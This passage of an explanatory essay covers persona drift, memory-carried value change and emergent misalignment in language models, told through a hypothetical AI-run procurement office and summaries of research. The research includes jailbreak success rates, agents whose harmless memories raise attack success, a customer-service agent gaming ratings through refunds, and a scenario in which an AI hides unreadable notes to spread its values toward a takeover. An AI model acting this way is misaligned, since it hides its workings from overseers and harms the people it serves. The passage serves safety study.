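Suppose $v$ has length one, $\tau$ is 10 and the current projection is 4. The minimum is −6, so the formula adds $6v$ and the projection becomes 10. If the projection is already 13, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The team set $\tau$ near the average value for the default persona and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

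Researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without capping, they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

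After a cut of that size, the jailbreaks would still work roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The team also picked the best result from a search over layers and caps, so performance on new prompts might be somewhat worse. The evidence that capping works on gradual drift is weaker, and comes from replaying a few of the bad conversations with the same user messages. In these replays, the capped models hedged about AI consciousness, recommended contact with other people and recognised the signs of distress.

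Capping shrinks the reachable set without changing any weights. In the scenario, though, the AI population would run the software that applies the cap and could turn it off. The cap would also preserve a cruel default persona just as well as a decent one.

### How examples add up

Conversation can also change a model by supplying examples of how to behave. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example as evidence about which character the model should be, much as the coin flips earlier were evidence about which coin was in use. Let $c$ be a target persona, $c'$ everything else, $x$ the context and $N$ the number of examples in it. Their formula for the odds is

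$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ is the log odds before any examples. It is determined by the weights and is strongly negative for a persona that safety training has suppressed. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of each additional example falls, so the fiftieth adds less than the fifth. The term $a\,m$ is the effect of steering, which pushes on the activations with strength $m$, as Lu and colleagues did. Steering shifts the starting odds, and examples then add evidence.

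The persona becomes more likely than not once the log odds pass zero. Without steering this happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the tipping point is 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 16.

| Examples in context | Chance of the persona, no steering | With steering worth 2 units |
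| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 9 | 5% | 27% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 81 | 95% | 99% |

The formula is smooth, but the behaviour can look abrupt because the probability hardly changes while the odds are very long, then changes quickly around the tipping point. Reaching that point takes more examples because each one adds less than the last. If every example counted equally, as in the simplest version of Wolf and colleagues' argument, 6 would be enough from the same starting odds.

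Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Each example paired a question about whether the model would say a certain statement with the persona's answer. With up to 128 examples, the formula's predictions for steering strengths it had not been fitted to had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and it predicted the tipping points almost as well. Two other models of similar size behaved similarly. But the formula fits averages over many prompts, the answers were only "yes" or "no", and every example pointed the same way, whereas notes in a real office would be mixed.

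Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation*, tried the same idea on larger models with examples that contained nothing harmful. They put biographical facts about Hitler into the context, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts and almost always did so after 15. Its answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned, though the post gives inconsistent figures for the size of the drop. On a scale of 0 to 100, the alignment score on the main questions fell from about 92 to either 53 or between 20 and 30. On a wider set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74.

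OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the models tested. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change in persona, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that facts shift the persona only if they point to a character that the training text describes in detail.

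They also concede that the effect is largely role-play, because models often work out that they are being asked to imitate someone. A commenter who tried a similar set-up on Llama got replies about the person, written in the third person. Whether the model is role-playing matters a great deal for judging whether its aims have changed, but it would matter less to people governed by an instance that was playing a dictator and had real powers.

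### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. Afonin and colleagues showed that bad examples in the context can have a similar effect without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what causes this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented eight examples of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in different ways, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

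Roughly 30% of the model's answers were misaligned when the examples appeared as questions and answers for it to continue, compared with fewer than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. The gap held for ten sets of examples, and for the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime. When one user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given the advice as examples recommended cutting off the user's social support, while the model given it as documents suggested learning the language gradually and meeting people.

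Telling the model to continue the style of the documents raised the rate from zero to 68%. The same instruction caused no harm when the documents contained safe advice, so the effect requires both bad content and some cue to continue it. The source of the text also mattered for some models. When instructed to continue, xAI's Grok 4.1 followed bad financial advice from its own earlier replies 35% of the time, but almost never followed the same advice from a software tool. Gemini followed the advice from both sources.

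Several strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no effect. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect on finance was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often. This doesn't fit a simple belief-updating model, in which more evidence should always strengthen the effect.

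For the procurement office, this suggests that how notes are written may matter as much as what they contain. A report that some offices skip the two-day wait gives instances information, but a file of past contracts with an instruction to handle new ones the same way gives them a pattern to continue, which seems more likely to spread into how they treat hearings and appeals. In all four of Liu and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that marked the examples as untrusted evidence cut misalignment from 40–56% to zero, and the model could still use facts from the marked text. A population could label its own notes that way if it thought it had reason to distrust them.

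This in-context effect may differ in kind from the effect of training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model trained on bad examples behaves worst on questions similar to its training data, while a model prompted to be evil shows no such pattern.

### Long sessions with newer models

Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and no models trained in step-by-step reasoning. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on stronger models in *ContextEcho*, a study of coding agents. They copied a real programming session of 9,643 steps at 12 points, asked each copy personal questions, such as what its favourite programming language was, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant.

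Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on questions about coding and themselves after the real session. Typically, a model that would otherwise have said it had no preferences said it liked Python. The change appeared early and didn't grow as the session went on. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most (by 1.2 points), GPT-6 barely changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

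Ding and colleagues measured something different from Lu and colleagues, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Lu's finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona. Ding's team scored tone and stated preferences, and their models still identified themselves as AI assistants. A model that says it likes Python may have no more harmful tendencies than before. The size of the effect also depends on the judge model. When Ding's team repeated the test on 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed on whether the average change was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale.

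There is good evidence that context can move some models a long way, and that the distance varies widely between models and kinds of context. A newer model that resists eight pieces of bad financial advice might still be moved by ten years of notes from its colleagues. Nobody has yet published a measurement of the Assistant Axis in a frontier model.

### What ends the drift

If a model has frozen weights and no memory between sessions, this kind of drift ends when the session closes, because the model computes its activations in the next session from its weights and the new context. The next session starts from the default persona, even if the last one contained a lot of distress or philosophy.

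Drift can also end within a session. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen was prompted to act as a broker of inside information and gave unethical help for several turns. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, its position on the axis returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts. Ding and colleagues found that one short reminder that the model is an AI assistant, with an example of a correctly formatted reply, restored the standard tone in nearly all their models. A reminder that didn't mention the persona restored strict output formats equally well, so the effect may be a general reset rather than one specific to the persona.

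Long-running agents make it less clear when a session has ended. When a coding agent's context fills up, software replaces the older text with a summary and the agent continues. Ding and colleagues compared answers before and after 169 such summaries and found almost no difference on average, which suggests that summarizing does not clear away drift. An instance that ran a ministry for a year could pass through hundreds of summaries without starting again from its default persona.

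## How shared memory carries changes between instances

Drift in a model's activations ends when the session closes, but notes the instance saved to memory remain and can carry a change past that point.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how this works in an agent with fixed weights. The agent receives a task $x$, and software searches the memory $M$ for relevant entries. The software adds the entries it finds, $M(x)$, to the prompt, and the agent responds with

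$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent running on weights $\theta$. After the task, the agent condenses a record of what it did and some feedback, such as a rating, into a short entry $E$. The memory grows from $M$ to $M \cup \{E\}$, and the next task starts from the larger memory and the same $\theta$.

Suppose an instance in the procurement office buys generators for a hospital during a power cut. It skips the two-day wait, the hospital thanks it, and it saves a note that urgent medical purchases can go ahead before publication. A month later, another instance has to buy hospital beds. It finds the note, decides that beds are medical too, skips the wait, and saves its own note without the word "urgent". A third instance, buying office chairs for the hospital, then finds two precedents for skipping the wait.

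Each instance has learned from experience in a fairly sensible way, but the office now has a practice that nobody chose. This is a ratchet, a process in which each round starts where the last one ended, so shifts can add up. The population stays inside its reachable set throughout. How far the practice spreads depends on which notes agents write and how strongly those notes affect the agents that read them.

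### What harmless experience does to a fixed model

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software repair tasks for three rounds and condensed its experience into written strategies. The team then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context.

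Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With them, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded. In the other 25% of cases, it neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted, so its willingness to help seems to have increased more than its success. The strategies came from ordinary repair work, and the weights were the same in both tests.

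This comparison involved one model and did not show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done the same. Zhao and colleagues' April 2026 study included a control for length and covered seven models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless web browsing or simulated housework, then faced harmful requests in the same kind of setting. At each step, the agent retrieved the three most relevant entries from its memory.

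With memories collected in advance, all seven models became less safe on all three safety tests. Attack success rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, by 3 to 12 points on the household test, and by 2 to 7 points on a second web test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on both web tests.

The table shows BrowserART results for agents that kept adding to their memories as they worked. For the control, the researchers removed the retrieved entries and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount.

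| Model | Attack success with no memory | With memories of harmless tasks | With longer instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

In the household test, too, the control stayed within about three points of the original rate, so the content of the memories caused most of the change. Retrieving more entries at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, although each entry was harmless.

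The researchers then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In many, the memory had supplied a general procedure, such as opening a container and placing something in it. In others, it described an action that is safe in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. Memories of completed tasks show how to proceed and contain few examples of stopping.

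The findings are also weaker evidence about aims because in some cases a memory only corrected the format of the agent's output, so that a harmful action it had already been trying to take went through. The agent had become more competent but no less cautious. Such cases made up at most 17% of the changed cases on BrowserART, but 18% to 39% in the household test.

The rest is a real but narrow change in disposition. The agents became more inclined to act on many kinds of harmful request and less inclined to refuse them. Nobody tested whether their aims had changed. Losing the habit of refusing could still matter a great deal to people living under a population of such agents, because a population in power would have few other restraints.

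Memories can also make agents more cautious. When the agents' memories included harmful tasks they had refused, safety declined less, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the decline worse.

Telling agents to be sceptical of their notes helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a label marking examples as untrusted completely removed the effect of bad advice. Perhaps such a label works better against bad advice than against accumulated useful working habits, which a model has no obvious reason to distrust.

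### Gradual decay and sudden change

Shao and colleagues also examined agents that train themselves, which let them compare changes in memory with changes in weights. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. In another, AgentGen, a model generates environments and planning tasks that are used to train an agent. Every model they tested from either method was less safe after this training, including the largest, an AgentGen model built on Llama 3.1 70B.

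The team ran Absolute-Zero on two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually, apparently a little with each stretch of training. As with the memories, the training material didn't need to contain anything harmful for this to happen. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero.

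A third method trained SEAgent, a computer-use agent, mainly on the steps where it had recently failed. The agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Memory produced a more abrupt change in a separate experiment with a customer service agent. The team ran the agent, which used Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 simulated rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until the test at round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

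A simple model shows how a memory can be stable for a long time and then shift to a new practice. Suppose a share $p$ of the contracts in a large file skipped the two-day wait. Each new instance draws three contracts at random, follows the practice used in at least two of them, and adds its own contract to the file. The chance that it skips the wait is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is less than $p$ when $p$ is below one half, so skipping tends to die out, but above one half it tends to take over.

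Now suppose the search favours highly rated contracts and faster work gets better ratings, so that a contract that skipped the wait is twice as likely to come up as one that didn't. Each draw returns a contract that skipped the wait with probability $q = 2p/(1+p)$, and the chance of skipping the wait becomes $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The tipping point falls from 50% to about 12%. Real models don't take a vote among their notes, so the figures are only illustrative. But a mild preference for well-rated memories can greatly reduce the number of bad precedents needed to change a practice.

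Shao and colleagues tested this pull toward past success more widely. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models. Without memory, none of the models behaved unsafely. With it, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent with a record of calming people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the rates don't measure how often misleading histories arise naturally.

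Training plausibly has gradual effects and memory sudden ones, because a training step usually changes the weights slightly, while a single retrieved note can change a whole decision. But the evidence for this contrast is limited. The service agent's collapse came from one simulation with ten test queries, and the self-trained models were much smaller and did different tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' household test, memory made agents less safe early on, and they mostly stayed at that level. No model recovered, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

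The practical difference may be more in how easy the change is to trace. The team could use the service agent's logs to identify the refund that started the trouble, but the self-trained models declined gradually, with no comparable moment.

A population of agents with frozen weights and carefully checked notes can still change through the way its agents are organised. Shao and colleagues let a program search for the best way to organise a group of coding agents. It settled on a harmless-looking arrangement in which three agents each write an answer and a further step combines them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and working malicious code is more detailed than a mock-up.

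### Undoing a change when the memory remains

A population that notices a bad change might try to reverse it by restoring the original instructions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether that is enough. It divides an agent into five layers, from the original training to later weight updates, with a written self-description and a memory in between. People can easily read and restore a self-description. They can also read a memory, but they can't easily tell how strongly it will affect later decisions.

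The first experiment used GPT-4.1 mini and five workplace tasks, such as deciding whether to release a security patch with incomplete information. The agent began with a self-description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that emphasised quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the cautious description and left the memories in place.

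A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was therefore

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The agent's score for matching its current self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6 because the description now called for caution and the answers still showed little of it.

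The experiment used one model and five tasks, so it can only illustrate the mechanism. The result also isn't very surprising, because the memories recorded that users liked fast answers, and an assistant that gives them may be respecting users' wishes. Still, the experiment shows why restoring the procurement office's rulebook might not bring back the two-day wait if the file still held hundreds of cases handled without it.

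A second pilot tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten tasks with three repetitions, for 240 answers in all. It measured how far the answers differed from the original agent's in wording and meaning. After the restoration, the average difference in meaning was still about 80% of what it had been with the new description and the memories together.

Tallam concedes that this doesn't show that the earlier change had persisted. The experiment had no condition that restored the description and also cleared the memory, so any change in context might have moved the answers by a similar amount. The memory in this pilot was also a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, the same whatever self-description the agent had been given. It contained nothing from the decisive persona, and its short entries may have encouraged short answers. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged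 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration.

### Values that motivate their own copying

In these experiments, the changes spread as a side effect of agents trying to do their jobs. An instance might also try to spread its values deliberately. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads by copying from one mind to another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, raised the possibility that advanced AI systems would host memes. Daniel Filan replied that memes need a population to mutate, reproduce and compete in. In a scenario from the same thread, a small number of AIs host ordinary human memes and seem perfectly aligned, until mass deployment turns them into a new environment where different memes do well.

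Alex Mallen develops the idea for AIs with long-term memory in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. If an instance in some contexts comes to care about having influence far into the future, it has a reason to write notes that persuade later instances to share its values, since that is one way to gain such influence. An instance that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason. Memory will therefore tend to spread long-term, influence-seeking values more than others, even if they start out rare. Mallen adds that many such values are dangerous.

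Mallen's example is an AI that dislikes some aspect of how its company treats AIs. Usually it does nothing important about it, but occasionally it saves a prominent note, in a form humans can't read, to make later instances care more about AI welfare. It hides the note because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over time the concern could grow strong enough to motivate a takeover of the company. Mallen grants that the AI's motive might be justified, and he calls the risk speculative because nobody has seen a clear case.

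A weaker version of this has happened with people carrying the changes between instances. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the "spiral personas" documented by the writer Adele Lopez. These are characters that appear in chatbot conversations and tend to persuade users to call them up in other chats, share the prompts that produce them, and post descriptions of them online. Herd describes similar cases in which chatbots, often calling themselves Nova, claim to be self-aware and to want to survive. Some people suspect that ChatGPT's memory feature makes this more common.

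These cases show that text recreating a persona can spread among models with frozen weights, and that personas encouraging copying do get copied. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither persona appears to have pursued power in any organised way. An instance with access to a shared memory wouldn't need a human to pass the text on.

### Would fixed weights stop them?

One commenter on Mallen's post thinks fixed weights make this kind of spread unlikely. The commenter argues that as long as the weights remain those of Claude or GPT, it is very hard to find a text that will turn the model into a schemer, meaning an AI that secretly works toward goals its developers didn't intend. The commenter doubts that anyone could find such a text for current models, even with a much more determined search than is likely to happen by accident.

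The critic also compares deployment with training. Both select for variations that score well, but training does so more strongly, and the critic thinks changes to the weights are less benign than changes to text. The critic therefore thinks a model that got through training without becoming power-seeking is unlikely to become so through its notes. The habits most likely to spread are those already common in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests. The critic admits that this argument is weaker if developers work hard to prevent scheming during training and do nothing about it afterwards.

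If a note shows its value only by surviving a review six months later, it goes through two rounds of selection a year. Notes that show their value immediately go through many more, so they should displace notes written by an instance with a long-term scheme.

Another commenter, defending the argument, replied that dangerous goals need not win such a contest from the start, since they might come later from an unusually ambitious task, reflection or ideology. An instance in training also has little reason to care about later instances, because its work disappears when the episode ends, whereas after release its successors may take over the same project. Suppose an instance working on a hard research problem notices that it could cheat. If it works honestly, selection may favour cheating versions over it, so it might start protecting its goals to finish the work. The defender agreed that good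 behaviour in training lowers the risk from memory, but thought this risk was still at least as large as the risk of scheming that begins in training.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many versions of a model might be specialising in different jobs at once. Most could remain harmless, but the chance that at least one goes wrong rises with their number, and that one could then influence the others through shared memory.

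For current models and written notes, the critic's position fits the experiments better. The agents studied by Shao and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues picked up bad working habits from their memories, roughly as the critic predicts, and none of the results involved a long-term plan. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues suggests that a text can draw out almost any behaviour a model is capable of, but it doesn't establish how easy it would be to find a text that makes the model scheme consistently over many sessions.

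The critic's argument applies less clearly to a population in power. The comparison with training depends on selection after release being brief and mild. If the population spent a century keeping notes from the offices that grew fastest and discarding the rest, selection would be neither brief nor mild, and reviews every six months would add up to 200 rounds. The critic also limits the claim to text memories and accepts that other kinds could be worse.

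A different objection is that some of the memes Mallen calls misaligned are already in the training data, including the idea that no one should have to work for others without freedom or pay. An AI that read a note arguing for this idea might be persuaded because the argument is good. In that case, the note would have given the AI a reason to act on values it already had.

### Stored conclusions that reorder aims

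Reflection can change aims even when no one sets out to spread new ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term value systematization for the move from many separate values to one broader principle, as when someone becomes a utilitarian. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives his comparison with physics, in which the utilitarian principle of maximising welfare, like relativity, gives clear answers where the older ideas gave none.

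The new answers can be better or much worse. An agent might extend moral concern to animals, or it might conclude that killing everyone would be justified because it would end all suffering. The process doesn't have to lead to utilitarianism, since an agent could organise the same starting intuitions around virtues, duties or the belief that nothing matters.

An agent might begin such reflection for practical reasons. To work out how to reach a goal, it often has to ask whether some smaller goal along the way is worth pursuing, and once it is used to asking this, it may start to ask it about its larger goals. Some developers encourage this kind of reflection. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them as its own.

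In the procurement office, an instance might notice that the two-day wait conflicts with an instruction to deliver supplies quickly. It decides that both rules exist to serve the public, saves this as a principle, and concludes that it can skip the wait whenever waiting serves no one. A later instance applies the principle to a public hearing that would delay a new clinic, and another applies it to an appeal by a man whose house stands in the clinic's way. The principle still sounds benevolent, and no instance has decided to ignore the public. But objections from outsiders used to count in their own right and now count only when an instance judges them useful, which is value drift if the principle stays in the file.

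Changes in beliefs about the world can reorder aims in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time consists only of psychological continuity. He inferred that there is no sharp line between one's future self and other people, and so no good reason to care greatly about the one and not at all about the other. Nearly identical copies would have unusual reasons to think about personal identity, and their conclusions could affect how they weigh their own interests against everyone else's.

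Herd suggests that repeated reflection might eventually lead an AI to a stable set of values, a process he calls value crystallization. He thinks it is hard to predict which values an AI would end up with. They might depend heavily on the order in which it came across particular ideas, or they might follow fairly reliably from its starting character.

Frozen weights could make the result more predictable. Each new instance reads the stored conclusions with the dispositions the model had at release, so an extreme principle has to convince a fresh reader every time. If the weights were changing too, the model judging the principle could already have shifted toward it. This protection is weaker when the file also contains the arguments that led to the principle, because the new instance would encounter them in the same order as its predecessors did. It is weakest when notes change behaviour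 without arguing for anything. The web agents in Zhao and colleagues' study became less safe after reading records of routine errands, which contained no conclusion for a careful reader to reject.

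## How a narrow weight update changes a model's whole character

Training can change the dispositions that each new instance brings to its notes. The most studied example is emergent misalignment, which bad examples in the context can imitate. Frozen weights are valuable protection if small updates of this kind can give a model aims that no text could have drawn out of it before, but less so if the updates mostly strengthen characters the model already had.

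### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a finished assistant, a short course of further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes. Afterwards, in answer to questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a desire to take over the world.

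A judge model scored the answers by much the same rule as in Liu and colleagues' study, so garbled text didn't count as misaligned. On eight questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team chose those eight after the fact because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

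The team also fine-tuned a copy on nearly the same text, but with the insecure code presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The new context changed the impression the examples give of the assistant, because writing unsafe code on request for a class isn't careless or malicious, as quietly handing it over would be.

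*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) sets out two explanations for why narrow training changes behaviour so broadly. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about who is writing. The model revises its estimate of the author, and its behaviour changes on every subject because it uses that estimate on every subject. This is close to the Bayesian account of prompts, with training examples in place of notes. On the accumulation account, training on code happens to change some weights that also serve other purposes, and the broad change in behaviour is a by-product. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model.

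### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which resemble the Assistant Axis but track single traits, such as evil or sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extract one. The researcher writes one prompt to bring out the trait and another to suppress it, collects answers under each, and keeps only those a judge model rates as coherent and in character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, and adding it while the model writes strengthens the trait. An evil model, for example, recommends keeping the cash when asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

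Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along one of these vectors and how strongly the model shows the trait afterwards. They also proposed catching dangerous data before training by running the training set through the model and measuring where it falls on the vectors.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested that second idea in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), using false but harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Among models trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more absurd. The vectors worked well here, as their measures of dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose with the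 level of wrongness in both the training data and the models trained on it.

Persona vectors did worse on a more realistic test. The researchers chose 12 recent facts that the model held firmly and trained it on a false version of each, using two sets of examples. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Both sets scored about the same on the persona vectors, so the vectors detected the falsehood but did not predict how much misalignment each set would cause. Filters for harmful content flagged almost nothing in either set.

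The more a model still represented the true fact as true after learning to say the opposite, the more misaligned it was. With one outlier left out, the correlation was 0.96 for the first set. A model that fully adopted the false fact was hardly misaligned.

This is more relevant to the procurement office than insecure code is. Suppose a tender goes wrong and the office trains its model on the official account that the process was fair, while everything else the model knows suggests that it wasn't. No example in the training set would look harmful, but by analogy with these experiments, the training might teach the model something about what sort of official it is.

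### A feature for toxic characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause without deciding in advance which traits to examine. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

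They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search went as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on the same questions and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top thousand or so.
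3. Strengthen each of these in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and weaken it in the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment falls.
4. Read the documents that activate the surviving features most strongly.

Ten features passed the screening. The strongest, called the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm. Different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour, so the model has more than one bad persona.

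The toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among those the team examined. It also gave early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, their tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero for misalignment on the main test. However, the team already knew that these models were misaligned in a particular way, and the researchers say that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

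Two further results favour the view that the model already had the character before the update. One comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned, sometimes mentioning a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the training is more likely to have selected a character the model already had than to have taught it a new one.

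The change also reversed quickly. In the model trained on insecure code, 35 small training steps on secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on good health advice, a different subject, cut them to 0.5%. Some bad behaviours, though, had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

### Removing the character before it can be learned

These studies found their features by comparing a model before and after bad training, so the training might have created the features. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the relevant directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, before any fine-tuning.

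The model wrote an answer under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran the answer through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so any difference in the activations must come from how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and kept the four main directions of difference in each, out of 5,120 dimensions. The four sets overlapped by about 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets. The shared part, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace, lies mostly outside the directions that track writing style.

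Removing the subspace means subtracting from every activation $h$ the part that lies within it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - U U^{\top} h$$

Nadaf applied this on every pass through the network while fine-tuning the model on bad data, so training could not use those directions. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had never been trained on bad data.

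| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Bad training | 27.7% |
| Bad training with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Bad training with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No training, persona subspace added at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

As more of the subspace was added to the untouched model, misalignment rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6% and then 19.8%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no misalignment. The subspace was enough to cause broad misalignment, and in this model broad misalignment didn't form without it.

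Timing mattered a great deal. When Nadaf removed the subspace only while an already misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. Three attempts to edit the bad disposition out of the weights afterwards left it in place. In one, about 97% of the structure re-formed inside the space Nadaf had just cleared. A population that discovered a bad update late might therefore find it easier to train the model back, as the OpenAI team did, or restore an old copy, than to edit the change out of the weights.

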